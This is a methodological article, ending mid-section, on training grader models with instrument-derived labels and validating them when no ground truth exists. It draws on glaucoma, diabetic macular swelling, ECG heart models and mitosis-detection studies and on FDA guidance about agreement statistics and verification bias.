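# Training graders on objective measurements and validating them against experts when there is no ground truth

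## References, labels and graders

A learned grader is a statistical model that scores cases in place of a human expert or a more expensive measurement. Eye doctors have built graders that detect signs of disease in photographs of the retina, and AI developers use language models to rate the answers of other language models. Building a grader requires cases that have already been scored, and trusting it requires something to compare its scores with. Correct answers for every case would meet both needs, but they are usually unavailable, so people have to choose a substitute. Doctors have long made such choices, because they routinely evaluate new tests for conditions that no existing test detects without error, and much of the vocabulary comes from medicine.

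Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and usually causes no symptoms until a late stage. A camera can photograph the back of the eye cheaply, and an ophthalmologist can then check the photo for signs of damage where the nerve leaves the eye. An optical coherence tomography (OCT) scanner costs more and uses light to measure the thickness of the eye's nerve fibre layer. Anton, Nolivos and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver and Intertest Agreement in Telemedicine Glaucoma Screening with Optic Disk Photos*, examined 1,006 people in Barcelona with both devices. Two ophthalmologists independently classified each person as a glaucoma suspect or not, and they disagreed on 238 people, about 24%.

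That figure covers the whole classification, which used photographs, scans and eye pressure together. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 for photographs alone and 0.51 for scans alone. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The figure for photographs calls for some caution because the paper prints the same value and confidence interval for the overall classification.

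The *ground truth* is the correct answer for a case, here whether the eye has glaucoma, even if no one can observe it. A *reference standard* is what people use to establish that answer. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* gives the usual definition, "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition", and adds that some researchers reserve the term "gold standard" for an error-free reference. Others use it more loosely. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Concordance in Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma Among Academic Glaucoma Subspecialists*, earlier studies often took experienced specialists' diagnoses as the gold standard. In that paper's data, agreement among three glaucoma experts was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.149, and the two who differed most gave inconsistent diagnoses for 60% of the eyes.

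An *objective reference* is a reference standard that comes from an instrument, a test or a recorded event and does not depend on a rater's opinion. The thickness that an OCT scanner reports qualifies, but an ophthalmologist's verdict on the OCT image does not, and the kappa of 0.51 in Barcelona indicates how much that verdict can depend on opinion. Objective references can still be wrong. The standard visual-field test, in which patients signal which faint lights they can see, involves no grader's opinion, yet Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) warn in *Estimating visual field loss from monoscopic optic disc photography using deep learning* that its results can vary widely when the same person repeats it.

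A *label* is the value that someone attaches to a case to train or check a model. One eye can have several labels, such as "suspect" from one ophthalmologist, "normal" from another, and a thickness of 82 micrometres from the scanner. The choice of label can affect who is identified as a suspect. Of the 201 people whom Anton and colleagues finally classed as suspects, 41 had signs only in the photograph and 24 only in the scan.

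### Training a grader and checking it

Whoever builds a grader chooses labels for training it and labels for checking it, and the two need not be the same. The training labels determine what the model estimates, and its builders can only make claims that the checking labels support. Writers often blur the two by calling both "ground truth". *Deep learning and optical coherence tomography in glaucoma*, for example, describes six studies that used OCT data as the "ground truth" for training models on photographs. Those studies took their training labels from an objective reference, but it is unclear from the description what they checked the models against.

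With instruments and experts as the possible sources, there are four combinations:

| | Checking against an instrument | Checking against experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on an instrument** | A team trains a model to predict OCT thickness from photographs, then compares its predictions with the OCT thickness of other eyes. | A team trains the same model, then compares its classifications with specialists' verdicts on the photographs. |
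| **Training on experts** | A team trains a model on specialists' verdicts, then compares its output with visual-field results. | A team trains a model on specialists' verdicts, then compares its output with other specialists' verdicts on new photographs. |

Medeiros and colleagues, whom the OCT review credits with the first grader of this kind, used OCT thickness for both training and checking. The other three entries are illustrations. A good result means something different in each design. If the instrument supplies both sets of labels, a good result shows that photographs contain information about thickness, which is narrower than showing that the grader detects glaucoma. If experts supply both, a grader can score well by repeating a mistake the experts share. Checking an expert-trained grader against an instrument can expose that mistake. If a grader is trained on an instrument and checked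 against experts, low agreement is hard to interpret because either side may be wrong.

Experts can also take part in a study without serving as its reference. *Artificial Intelligence to Aid Glaucoma Diagnosis and Monitoring* describes how Jammal and colleagues compared the OCT-trained grader with two glaucoma specialists on 490 photographs, using repeated visual-field loss as the reference for both. Either the grader or the specialists could therefore prove more accurate. If the researchers had instead scored the grader by its agreement with the specialists, it could at best have equalled them, and every case that it got right and they got wrong would have counted as an error by the grader.

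### What "no ground truth" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and a method that works in one of them may be useless in another.

Sometimes the answer can be obtained, but it costs too much or arrives too late. A clinic could in principle give everyone it screens a full examination, and it could learn which eyes lose vision by following patients over time. Obtaining the answer for even some of the cases helps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic devices, recommends this in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). If a reference standard is available but impractical, the FDA advises developers to apply it to a subset of people, for instance a random one, and adjust their estimates to allow for the rest. Without this adjustment, the ordinary formulas give biased results when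 only part of the group has a reference result.

In other cases, researchers can reach the answer only through an imperfect measurement, however much time or money they spend. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, say that most conditions lack a single error-free test. Glaucoma is one of them, and in the comparison by Jammal and colleagues, the group with normal visual fields may have included some eyes with the disease. A subset with "good" labels is then only as accurate as the measurement behind it. Researchers can combine several imperfect references or build a statistical model of their errors, and Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, sorted the methods for missing and non-existent gold standards into four main groups. The FDA warns that different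 error models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of a test's accuracy, and that the assumptions that separate them are often difficult to verify. It therefore asks for a range of results under several models.

There may also be no fact apart from people's judgement. Whether a eulogy is moving or a chatbot's reply is courteous depends on how people respond to it. A grader can still predict how a given group of people would rate the eulogy, and its builders can check that prediction. But the raters have no error rate to estimate, because there is no right answer. A statistical model that treats disagreement as error around a hidden right answer will still produce an error rate from their ratings, and users cannot tell from the output that the model assumed a right answer exists.

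Disagreement among raters does not by itself show which of these situations applies. The kappa of 0.149 among glaucoma experts could reflect a real condition that is hard to see, different ideas of where glaucoma begins, or some of each. The boundary is not sharp in medicine either. The FDA acknowledges that "opinion and practice" in the professional community determine which method counts as the best available, and it cites the diagnosis of lupus or rheumatoid arthritis under a professional society's guidelines as an example of a reference standard. Such diagnoses depend partly on convention, but once the convention is fixed, they can be right or wrong under it, so these cases are closer to imperfect measurement than to matters of taste.

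### The two-by-two table

When a reference standard does exist and the grader's output is a yes or a no, a table with four cells contains everything that the usual accuracy figures need. The FDA's worked example has 220 people, of whom 51 have the condition:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test positive** | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| **Test negative** | 7 | 168 | 175 |
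| **Total** | 51 | 169 | 220 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test classifies as positive, here 44 of 51 (86.3%). *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test classifies as negative, here 168 of 169 (99.4%). Each is calculated from a single column. With only 51 people in the first column, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74.3% to 93.2%.

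A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which we can find by reading across a row. Of the 45 positive results, 44 are right, so the *positive predictive value* is 97.8%. Of the 175 negative results, 168 are right, so the *negative predictive value* is 96.0%. These figures depend on *prevalence*, the share of people in the group who have the condition, which here is 51 of 220, or 23.2%. If there were four times as many people without the condition and the test worked equally well, it would produce 4 false positives and the same 44 true ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 91.7%. Anton and colleagues put the prevalence of glaucoma among Spaniards over 40 at 2.1%. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 76%, so roughly one positive result in four would be false.

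Developers often test graders on groups with a far higher prevalence, because a random sample would contain few cases. In *Development of a deep residual learning algorithm to screen for glaucoma*, Shibata, Tanito and colleagues (2018) tested their model on 60 eyes with glaucoma and 50 normal ones, a prevalence of 55%. Such a set can be used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but its predictive values would be of little use to a screening clinic. Even sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of easy and hard cases. The FDA warns that a test will look better than it will be in use if the study includes only very healthy and severely ill people.

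### When the comparator is not a reference standard

Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful only if the columns of the table represent the true condition, or at least the best available account of it. A developer who compares a new test with an older test, or with a few doctors' opinions, can do the same calculations from the same four cells. But the FDA recommends calling the results *positive percent agreement* instead of sensitivity and *negative percent agreement* instead of specificity. It also asks for the full table, a description of the comparator and confidence intervals. Predictive values can't be estimated, because nobody knows the true status of the people in the study.

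The guidance dates from March 2007. The FDA's website still marks it as final, and it does not appear in the FDA's list for medical devices, *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*, which has entries up to March 2026. The guidance has never been binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and developers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance covers only tests with two possible results, so it doesn't apply to a grader that outputs a thickness in micrometres until somebody sets a cut-off.

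The FDA's example shows why the change of name matters. An older test classifies 44 of 220 people as positive, and the new test agrees on 40 of them, so the positive percent agreement is 90.9%. Calling that figure "sensitivity" would overstate the new test's actual sensitivity, which is 86.3%. For negatives, the agreement of 97.2% would understate the specificity of 99.4%. The two tests agree on 211 people but are both wrong about 7 of those, and a developer who had only the older test for comparison would count those 7 as correct.

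Agreement figures also depend on which test is used as the reference. The new test matches 40 of the older test's 44 positives, while the older test matches 40 of the new test's 45. The figures depend on prevalence too. With four times as many healthy people in the group, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. Overall agreement can hide large differences between tests. In another of the FDA's examples, two new tests each agree with the comparator on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matches 67.8% of the comparator's positives and the other 97.6%. For this reason, the FDA discourages developers from reporting overall agreement, or kappa, on its own.

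Expert judgement may still serve as a reference standard. Where no reference standard is available, the FDA suggests that an expert panel may be able to construct one by agreeing on clinical criteria, ideally before anyone collects a specimen and always independently of the new test's results. Developers can then report sensitivity and specificity under the constructed standard if they describe it on the label. The same specialists could therefore supply a reference standard if they agreed on criteria in this way, but only a comparator if they just gave their opinions.

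The FDA objects most strongly to a practice it calls discrepant resolution. The developer compares the new test with an imperfect comparator, sends only the disagreements to a third test, and revises the table using the third test's results. In the example there are 9 disagreements, the third test agrees with the new one in 8 of them, and apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. This revision can only move people from disagreement to agreement, so even replacing the third test with a coin flip would improve the figure. The 7 people whom both tests misclassified are still counted as correct. To estimate accuracy properly, the developer has to apply a reference standard to at least some of the cases on which the first two tests agree.

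Panels of human raters often work in a similar way. In Barcelona, two glaucoma experts decided the 238 cases on which the first two ophthalmologists disagreed, and the ophthalmologists' answer stood wherever they agreed. This procedure is less objectionable than discrepant resolution because no new test influenced which cases the experts reviewed, but the study still had no check on errors that both ophthalmologists made.

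## Deriving labels from a measurement

A grader trained on experts' verdicts can inherit mistakes that the experts share, so some developers take the training labels from an instrument instead. They train the grader on people who have had both a cheap examination and a better, more expensive one, using the cheap examination as the input and the better one's result as the label. The grader can then estimate the better examination's result for people who have had only the cheap one.

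Developers first choose the reference measurement and decide who will undergo it. They pair each measurement with an inexpensive input from the same case, taken close enough in time that the answer is unlikely to have changed. They turn the measurement into a label, which may be the number itself or a yes or no. Then they split the data by person, train the model on one part, and test it on people whose data was not used in training. Training is now fairly routine, and the earlier choices largely determine what a good result means.

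The reference should come from something other than the model's own input, but often it doesn't. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of AI systems that detect inflammation at the root tip of a tooth, covers 44 studies. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the model received, and only eight used a reference independent of that image. The review also cites work on jaws from human cadavers, in which raters found 16% of the lesions revealed by tissue microscopy when they used a single X-ray film and 89% when they used a three-dimensional X-ray scan. If a model were trained on readings of the films, most diseased roots in its training data would be labeled "healthy".

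### Pairing photographs with scans

In *From Machine to Machine*, Medeiros, Jammal and Thompson (2018) built their OCT-trained glaucoma grader from the records of patients at the Duke Eye Center in North Carolina who had both photographs and scans taken over several years. Their label was the average thickness of the nerve fibre layer, which the scanner's software calculates from 1,536 points on a circle around the optic nerve. They matched each photograph to the scan of the same eye closest in date and kept the pair if the two were no more than six months apart. Glaucoma usually progresses slowly, so six months is probably short enough for most eyes, but any change in the nerve fibre layer between the photograph and the scan adds error to the label.

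This gave them 32,820 pairs from 2,312 eyes of 1,198 people, or about 27 pairs per person. The team assigned whole patients to either training or testing, in a split of about 80% to 20%. The test set had 6,292 pairs from 240 people. If the team had split the pairs at random, almost everyone in the test set would also have had photographs in the training set, and the network could have scored well by recognizing a familiar eye's blood vessels and reproducing its thickness. They also resampled people rather than photographs to calculate confidence intervals, because 6,292 photographs of 240 people contain far less independent information than the same number of photographs of different people.

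Splitting the data by patient does not prevent every leak. Ebrahimi, Dadzie and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Prediction of Retinal Thickness from Near-Infrared Fundus Photography*, predicted central retinal thickness in 531 eyes. They divided the patients into five groups, then trained on four and held out the fifth, in rotation. But in each round they saved the version of the model with the lowest error on the held-out patients and reported its performance on those same patients, so their results are probably a little optimistic. Ohn, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Generation of Retinal Nerve Fibre Layer Thickness Maps*, had enough data to avoid this. They used one eye from each of 5,000 patients, with 3,500 patients for training, 1,000 for choosing between versions and 500 for the final test. Each patient's photograph and scan also date from the same day, which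 removes the six-month gap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues took the input image and the scan with the same machine, so the two line up almost exactly. But that machine is the expensive OCT device that the method is supposed to replace, and they acknowledge that images from other devices may give worse results. A grader meant for a cheap camera needs at least some pairs in which the input comes from that camera.

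The Duke network was first trained to classify everyday pictures, a common approach when medical images are scarce. After further training on the eye photographs, its average prediction in the test set was 83.3 μm, against an average scan thickness of 82.5 μm. The correlation between prediction and scan was 0.832, and the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction, was 7.39 μm.

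The team then tested how well the predicted thickness separated eyes with glaucoma from healthy ones, a diagnosis the grader had not been trained on. They defined glaucoma as repeated visual-field loss together with signs of damage at a clinical examination. They measured the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye has a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.944 for the predictions and 0.940 for the scans. This is good evidence that the photographs contain most of the useful information in the average thickness, at least for telling those two groups apart. The comparison left out the 164 of 463 test eyes that doctors had classed as suspects, which are the eyes a doctor would most want help with.

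### What a small average error hides

The average error is 7.39 μm, compared with a typical thickness of 82 μm. The *limits of agreement*, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two measurements, are a better guide to the error for a single eye. Medeiros and colleagues report limits of −18.5 to 17.5 μm.

The mean absolute error and the limits of agreement describe the same errors. Limits of agreement extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean difference, so a range of 36 μm implies a standard deviation of about 9.2 μm. If errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 of the standard deviation. That would be 7.3 μm here, very close to the reported value, and about one eye in nine would have an error more than twice the average.

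If the grader predicts 83 μm for a patient, the scanner measurement would probably be between 65 and 101 μm. In the test set, eyes with glaucoma averaged 68.8 μm on the scanner and healthy eyes averaged 97.6 μm, so the range includes both averages. The predictions are much more useful for a group because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. This is why the overall means of the predictions and the scanner measurements differ by less than 1 μm.

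Part of the disagreement comes from the reference scans. The paper cites an earlier study in which thickness readings from one brand of OCT scanner accounted for 70% of the variation in another brand's readings. The photographs accounted for 69% of the variation in the scans. The two studies examined different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that we can't expect a grader to match one scanner perfectly when a second scanner doesn't.

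The grader also underestimated the difference between healthy eyes and eyes with glaucoma, predicting an average gap of 25.1 μm when the measured gap was 28.8 μm. For eyes with glaucoma, its average prediction was 71.0 μm and the average measurement was 68.8 μm, so it made them look healthier than they were. For healthy eyes, its average prediction was 96.1 μm and the average measurement was 97.6 μm, so it made them look slightly worse.

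This happens with almost any model trained to keep its errors small. When several eyes have photographs that give the model about the same information, predicting their average thickness minimizes the squared error. The predictions are therefore too high for unusually thin eyes in that group and too low for unusually thick ones. The less information the photographs contain about thickness, the closer all the predictions are to the overall mean. If the model always predicted these averages exactly, the spread of its predictions would equal the spread of the measurements multiplied by the correlation, here 16.8 × 0.832, or 14.0 μm. The actual spread was 14.5 μm. Stretching the predictions back to the original spread would increase the average error. Reducing both the error and the narrowing of the spread requires a more informative input.

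The pull towards the mean matters most at the extremes. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' study of the central retina, disease thickens the tissue, and the model tended to underestimate the thickest retinas. For eyes with a central thickness above 360 μm, the mean absolute error was 93 μm. The team attributes this partly to the small number of severe cases in the training data, so averaging may not fully explain it.

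It also means a cut-off designed for the instrument may not suit the grader. Ebrahimi and colleagues used 300 μm to define central swelling, and at that cut-off the model detected 85 of 123 swollen eyes, a sensitivity of 69.1%. At 280 μm, sensitivity rose to 79.8% but specificity fell from 88.7% to 73.7%. The percentages only fit a fixed group of about 124 swollen eyes, so the team seems to have lowered the cut-off for the model's predictions without changing the definition of swelling. A clinic that wanted to miss fewer cases could do the same if it chose the new cut-off on one group of patients and tested it on another.

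### Macular swelling and hand-placed calipers

Diabetes can make the macula, the central part of the retina, swell with fluid. Doctors use OCT to decide who needs treatment, but screening programmes mostly have only photographs. Their graders look for hard exudates, small fatty deposits near the centre of the macula, as an indirect sign of swelling. Exudates are a poor sign, since in one study only 42% of patients who had them had macular swelling on OCT.

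Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, trained a model to predict from a photograph whether a scan would show the centre of the macula to be at least 250 μm thick. They used 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok and tested the model on 1,033 photographs of 697 other patients. Three retinal specialists from the United States graded the same test photographs. They later repeated the comparison on 990 photographs from the United States, with certified screening graders in place of the specialists.

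| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Kappa with the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thai test set, 27.2% swollen** | | | | |
| Model | 85% | 80% | 61% | 0.57 |
| Three specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% | 36–38% | 0.21–0.24 |
| **US test set, 7.8% swollen** | | | | |
| Model | 57% | 91% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Screening graders | 55% | 79% | 18% | 0.17 |

Because the team set the model's cut-off to match the specialists' sensitivity, the model's advantage appears in its specificity. Among Thai patients without swelling, the specialists wrongly flagged at least half and the model a fifth. The comparison favoured the specialists in one respect, because they could decline to grade photographs they found unreadable, while the model had to score all 1,033.

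In another respect, the comparison favoured the model, which was trained on thousands of examples of the exact label. The specialists applied a rule about exudates that dates from an older standard of care. Their kappas of 0.21 to 0.24 may reflect the rule's weakness as much as their skill at applying it, although the model still outperformed them when the team tried other common criteria. If the researchers had trained the model on the specialists' grades, it would have learned the weak rule.

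The Thai label was less automatic than the phrase "OCT-derived" suggests. The scanner's own figure for central thickness was missing for some eyes, so two doctors measured every eye by hand. They found the centre of the fovea on the scan image, placed a straight measuring line across the retina and recorded its length. A senior specialist rechecked a random 5% of the patients. The doctors therefore had to judge where the centre was and where the layers began and ended. This leaves some room for opinion, though much less than asking whether a retina looks swollen. The same model also learned to predict fluid in or under the retina, and those labels depended on a person deciding whether the scan showed dark spaces.

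So "objective" is a matter of degree, and automatic software also makes errors. *Deep learning and optical coherence tomography in glaucoma* reports that mistakes in tracing the layers may affect more than 40% of OCT scans. The review also classified the labels in 45 studies of models that read OCT scans of the back of the eye. People had graded the scans in 20 studies, and only seven used the software's automatic output. Readers of a study that trained a model "on OCT" therefore still have to find out who or what produced the labels.

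On the US photographs the model's sensitivity fell from 85% to 57%. Some of that fall came from the cut-off, which the researchers again set to match the human graders, whose sensitivity was only 55%. A lower cut-off would have found more of the swollen eyes but reduced the model's 91% specificity. Varadarajan and colleagues still accept that the model performed worse on this set, and the reason is hard to identify because several things changed at once. The US clinics used a different camera and scanner. Software measured the average thickness of a central area, where the Thai doctors had measured a single point, and the threshold was 300 μm. Only the Thai set excluded patients with several other eye conditions. Only about 77 of the US photographs showed swollen eyes, so the confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 47% to 69%.

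The fall in positive predictive value from 61% to 35% is easier to explain, because the lower prevalence would have cut it to about 26% with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Higher specificity kept it from falling that far. The model still did better than the human graders in both countries, and that comparison is more reliable than any of the absolute figures.

### Numbers, cut-offs and combined tests

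Medeiros and colleagues kept the measurement as a number, while Varadarajan and colleagues reduced it to a yes or no, which discards information. With a threshold of 250 μm, retinas of 249 and 251 μm get opposite labels, and retinas of 251 and 600 μm get the same one. Sensitivity then counts every missed eye equally, however far it is above the threshold. Of the swollen eyes that Varadarajan's model missed, 35% were thinner than 275 μm, close to the threshold. The same was true of 17% of the eyes the specialists missed, so a larger share of their misses had obvious thickening.

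With a number, users can also choose a threshold later or follow one person over time. Yes-or-no labels are convenient if the decision is yes or no and the profession has agreed on a threshold, as in the major treatment trials for macular swelling. But a threshold is specific to a particular machine and way of measuring. The Thai doctors left out the pigmented layer at the back of the retina, and Ebrahimi and colleagues included it, so 250 μm in one study and 300 μm in the other are closer than they look. Developers who merge datasets with different measuring conventions will give similar eyes different labels.

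A single number can be too crude a label. In one test case that Medeiros and colleagues show, the grader gave a 72% probability of abnormality to an eye with a normal average thickness. This counted as an error, but the photograph showed thinning in one part of the nerve's rim that was hidden in the average, so the grader may well have been right.

For this reason some recent work uses the whole thickness map as the label. Ohn and colleagues trained four networks to produce this map from a photograph. The best reached a structural similarity of 0.916 with the real map, where 1 means identical. They compare this with 0.44 for another group's earlier model, trained on 1,120 eyes, but the two groups tested on different patients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A bigger concern is that they measured only image similarity. Maps of different eyes share much of their layout, so a map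 could score well and still miss the small defect that a doctor needs to see. All 5,000 patients had glaucoma, and the team did not check whether the maps could distinguish them from healthy people or predict visual-field loss. There is therefore weaker evidence that this label is clinically useful than there is for the 2018 label, even though the map contains more information.

Developers can also combine several tests into a *composite reference*. *An objective structural and functional reference standard in glaucoma* (Mariottoni, Jammal and colleagues, 2021) counted an eye as glaucomatous only if the scan showed an abnormally thin nerve fibre layer and the visual-field test showed corresponding loss. An eye with thinning in the upper part of the layer, for example, had to show loss in the lower half of the visual field. To count as healthy, an eye had to be normal on every criterion from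 both tests. If the two tests go wrong for different reasons, they are less likely to be wrong together, so these labels should contain fewer false positives than labels from either test alone.

This approach leaves many eyes without a usable label. A third of the photographs (4,899) came from eyes that met neither definition, and the team excluded them from both the training and the main test. On the remaining photographs, the model had a sensitivity of 77.3% at a specificity of 95%. Its sensitivity for early glaucoma was 60.4%. When the team applied the model to the excluded eyes, its estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.2% to 82.4%.

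Mariottoni and colleagues say that excluding doubtful eyes made the accuracy figures more relevant to screening, where the aim is to find established disease. I think this is too generous, since a screening programme can't exclude doubtful eyes before examining them. The paper's example has the same problem. In it, a person from a population with a 5% rate of glaucoma has a 66% probability of disease after a score in the highest category, but the calculation assumes that everyone is either clearly healthy or clearly diseased.

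They also asked glaucoma specialists to classify a sample of the scans and visual fields. The specialists' verdicts agreed with the composite rule, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. (Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as "suspect" against "glaucoma".) Because the specialists looked at the same two tests that the rule used, their agreement is good evidence that the rule captures how specialists read those tests, but it can't reveal errors in the tests themselves.

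Heart researchers often combine tests in the opposite way and count a person as diseased if any one of several findings is present. EchoNext is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its developers took the labels from echocardiograms, ultrasound scans of the heart. A weak pumping chamber, a thickened wall, a diseased valve or fluid around the heart can each make the label positive. According to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, the developers had more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients, and the model reached an AUC of about 0.85.

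An "any of these" rule raises prevalence, which raises the positive predictive value. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review, reports this benefit for rECHOmmend, a similar ECG model. But a positive result no longer shows which disease the patient has, and the cutoffs still vary between models. rECHOmmend counts a heart as weak if its main chamber pumps out 50% or less of its blood with each beat, whereas EchoNext uses 45%. A patient at 48% with no other findings would be positive for structural heart disease under rECHOmmend's label but not EchoNext's.

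### Who gets measured

These datasets include only cases where somebody had the expensive test. Sometimes developers also select cases deliberately, which changes what the label means. *Deep Learning Prediction of Personalized Peripapillary Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer Thickness Norms* (Yildiz, Zha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict nerve fibre thickness from images of the retina, using only eyes that had passed a visual-field test within 30 days of the scan. The model is meant to output the thickness an eye would have if it were healthy, which a doctor can compare with the actual thickness to look for damage. Medeiros and colleagues used a similar measurement but included damaged eyes, so their grader estimates the eye's actual nerve fibre thickness.

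More often, doctors decide who gets the test for reasons unrelated to the research. Varadarajan's Thai patients had all come to a specialist retina clinic, and more of them had severe disease than patients in a screening programme would. Whether someone gets an echocardiogram depends on access, cost and referral. Suppose two people have identical ECGs, and only the one who is short of breath gets an echocardiogram. A model trained on people like her estimates how often heart disease occurs among patients with that ECG whom a doctor chose to scan. For everybody else with the same ECG, the estimate is likely to be too high. The bias disappears only if, among people with the same input, the decision to measure is unrelated to whether they have the disease.

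Selection can distort a grader's evaluation even more than its training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A grader flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. The clinic then gives an expensive test to everyone the grader flagged but to only one in ten of the others. The test will find about 2 of the 20 missed cases and confirm that about 81 of the 810 unflagged healthy people are healthy. Among the people tested, this selection alone raises the apparent sensitivity to 98% (80 of 82) and lowers the apparent specificity to 47% (81 of 171).

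This is *partial verification bias*, and it is common. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, calls it the main limitation of their reference standards. Only seven of the studies looked up women with negative screens in a cancer registry, and the other six counted only the cancers that screening had found. Pathologists generally examine only the thyroid nodules that surgeons have removed. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* warns that AI models trained and tested on patients who had surgery probably look better than they would among the people doctors have to triage.

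A model's training data can also leave out the difficult cases entirely. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes a model for appendicitis in children that Maleš and colleagues developed in 2024 using data from 551 children who had all had an operation. Pathologists had examined every appendix, so the labels were about as good as they could be. But doctors operate when they are already fairly confident, and the model had no examples of the children they had decided to watch or send home.

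Selection creates a different problem when healthy and diseased cases come from different places. In *A vision transformer model for the detection of glaucoma*, Bouris, Leyva and colleagues (2026) used expert labels, and their model made one mistake on 204 test photographs. However, all the eyes with glaucoma came from one Californian clinic, while more than 90% of the healthy eyes came from two Spanish databases with different cameras, so the model might have learned to recognise the camera. They acknowledge this possibility, and their further test on 956 eyes with more advanced glaucoma does not rule it out because that set had no healthy eyes. Labels from an instrument would not have removed this problem. Medeiros and colleagues largely avoided it by using photographs of healthy and diseased eyes from the same clinic and the same type of camera.

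The most reliable remedy is to decide in advance who gets measured and to choose some of them at random. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (2026), researchers screened children for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. They gave a full echocardiogram to every child with a positive screen and to a random sample of those with a negative one. For the remaining children, they estimated the missing diagnoses from the screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade, and repeated the estimation 70 times to allow for the uncertainty. In the imaginary clinic above, which measured a tenth of the people with negative results, counting each of them ten times brings the sensitivity back to 80% and the specificity to 90%. This only works if the clinic picked that tenth at random. If doctors had chosen the people who worried them most,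 the weighted figures would still be wrong, and the clinic couldn't detect the error from the data.

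## Checking that the label fits the input and the purpose

An accurate measurement can still make a bad label, even if the developers choose their cases well. Sometimes the grader's input lacks what the instrument detected (an *information mismatch*), and sometimes the instrument measures something other than what the grader's users care about. Research on dividing tumour cells shows how to detect an information mismatch, and research on painful knees shows how much the choice of what to measure can matter.

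### Dividing cells and a second stain

Pathologists count dividing cells in tumour tissue because a high count usually means a more aggressive cancer. With the ordinary stain, haematoxylin and eosin, they recognise these cells by the shape of their chromosomes, but dying cells and dark nuclei can look similar, so pathologists often disagree. An antibody stain called PHH3 turns dividing cells brown, which makes them much easier to find, but it costs more than the ordinary stain and hospitals rarely use it for routine counts.

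A laboratory can scan a slide with the ordinary stain, wash the stain out, apply the antibody to the same tissue and scan it again. Tellez, Balkenhol and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, used such pairs of scans to train a detector that takes only the ordinary-stain scan as input. With about two hours of labelling per observer, they produced a training set of 22,000 dividing cells from the slides of a few patients, when public datasets had at most 1,500.

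When Tellez and colleagues tested the detector against pathologists' labels, its precision (positive predictive value) was only 0.467. A trainee pathologist then reviewed all 181 of the detector's marks without knowing the labels and accepted 128, a precision of 0.707. Tellez and colleagues concluded that the original pathologists had probably missed real dividing cells, and took this as support for using the antibody as the reference. They may be right, but they relied on a single reviewer who saw only cells the detector had marked.

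*Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts* (Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues, 2024) tested whether antibody-assisted labels are better for a detector of this kind. Thirteen pathologists marked dividing cells in 20 areas of human and canine tumours using the ordinary stain. After a four-week break, they repeated the task with the antibody image as an overlay they could fade in and out.

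The team compared each pathologist with the consensus of the other twelve, which included every cell that at least six of them had marked. The measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cells that both the pathologist and the consensus marked, FP the number that only the pathologist marked, and FN the number that only the consensus marked. F1 combines precision with recall (also called sensitivity). It leaves out true negatives, which suits this task because a slide contains a huge number of cells that nobody would think of marking.

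With the antibody image, average F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.74, precision from 0.53 to 0.78, and recall from 0.67 to 0.77, although the change in recall was not statistically significant. The number of cells that at least six pathologists marked rose from 252 to 549, with 308 added and 11 lost.

All 308 should have been recognisable in the ordinary stain, because the analysis excluded cells that the pathologists had categorised as identifiable only from the antibody. To check this, the team showed three experienced pathologists the new cells in the ordinary stain alone, mixed with look-alikes that made up a third of the images. At least two of the three judged 172 of the 308 unrecognisable. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias: once the pathologists labelling the cells had seen the brown stain, they believed they could also see the signs of division in the ordinary stain.

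The figure of 172 is rough, because the three reviewers agreed poorly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20). But such cells are to be expected, because the antibody also marks cells at the very start of division, before their chromosomes have a distinctive shape, and 48% of the new cells were in the early phases. The other 136 new cells were recognisable, so the pathologists had probably overlooked them the first time. The antibody therefore corrected real omissions and also added cells that the ordinary stain doesn't show, and the rise in agreement doesn't separate the two effects.

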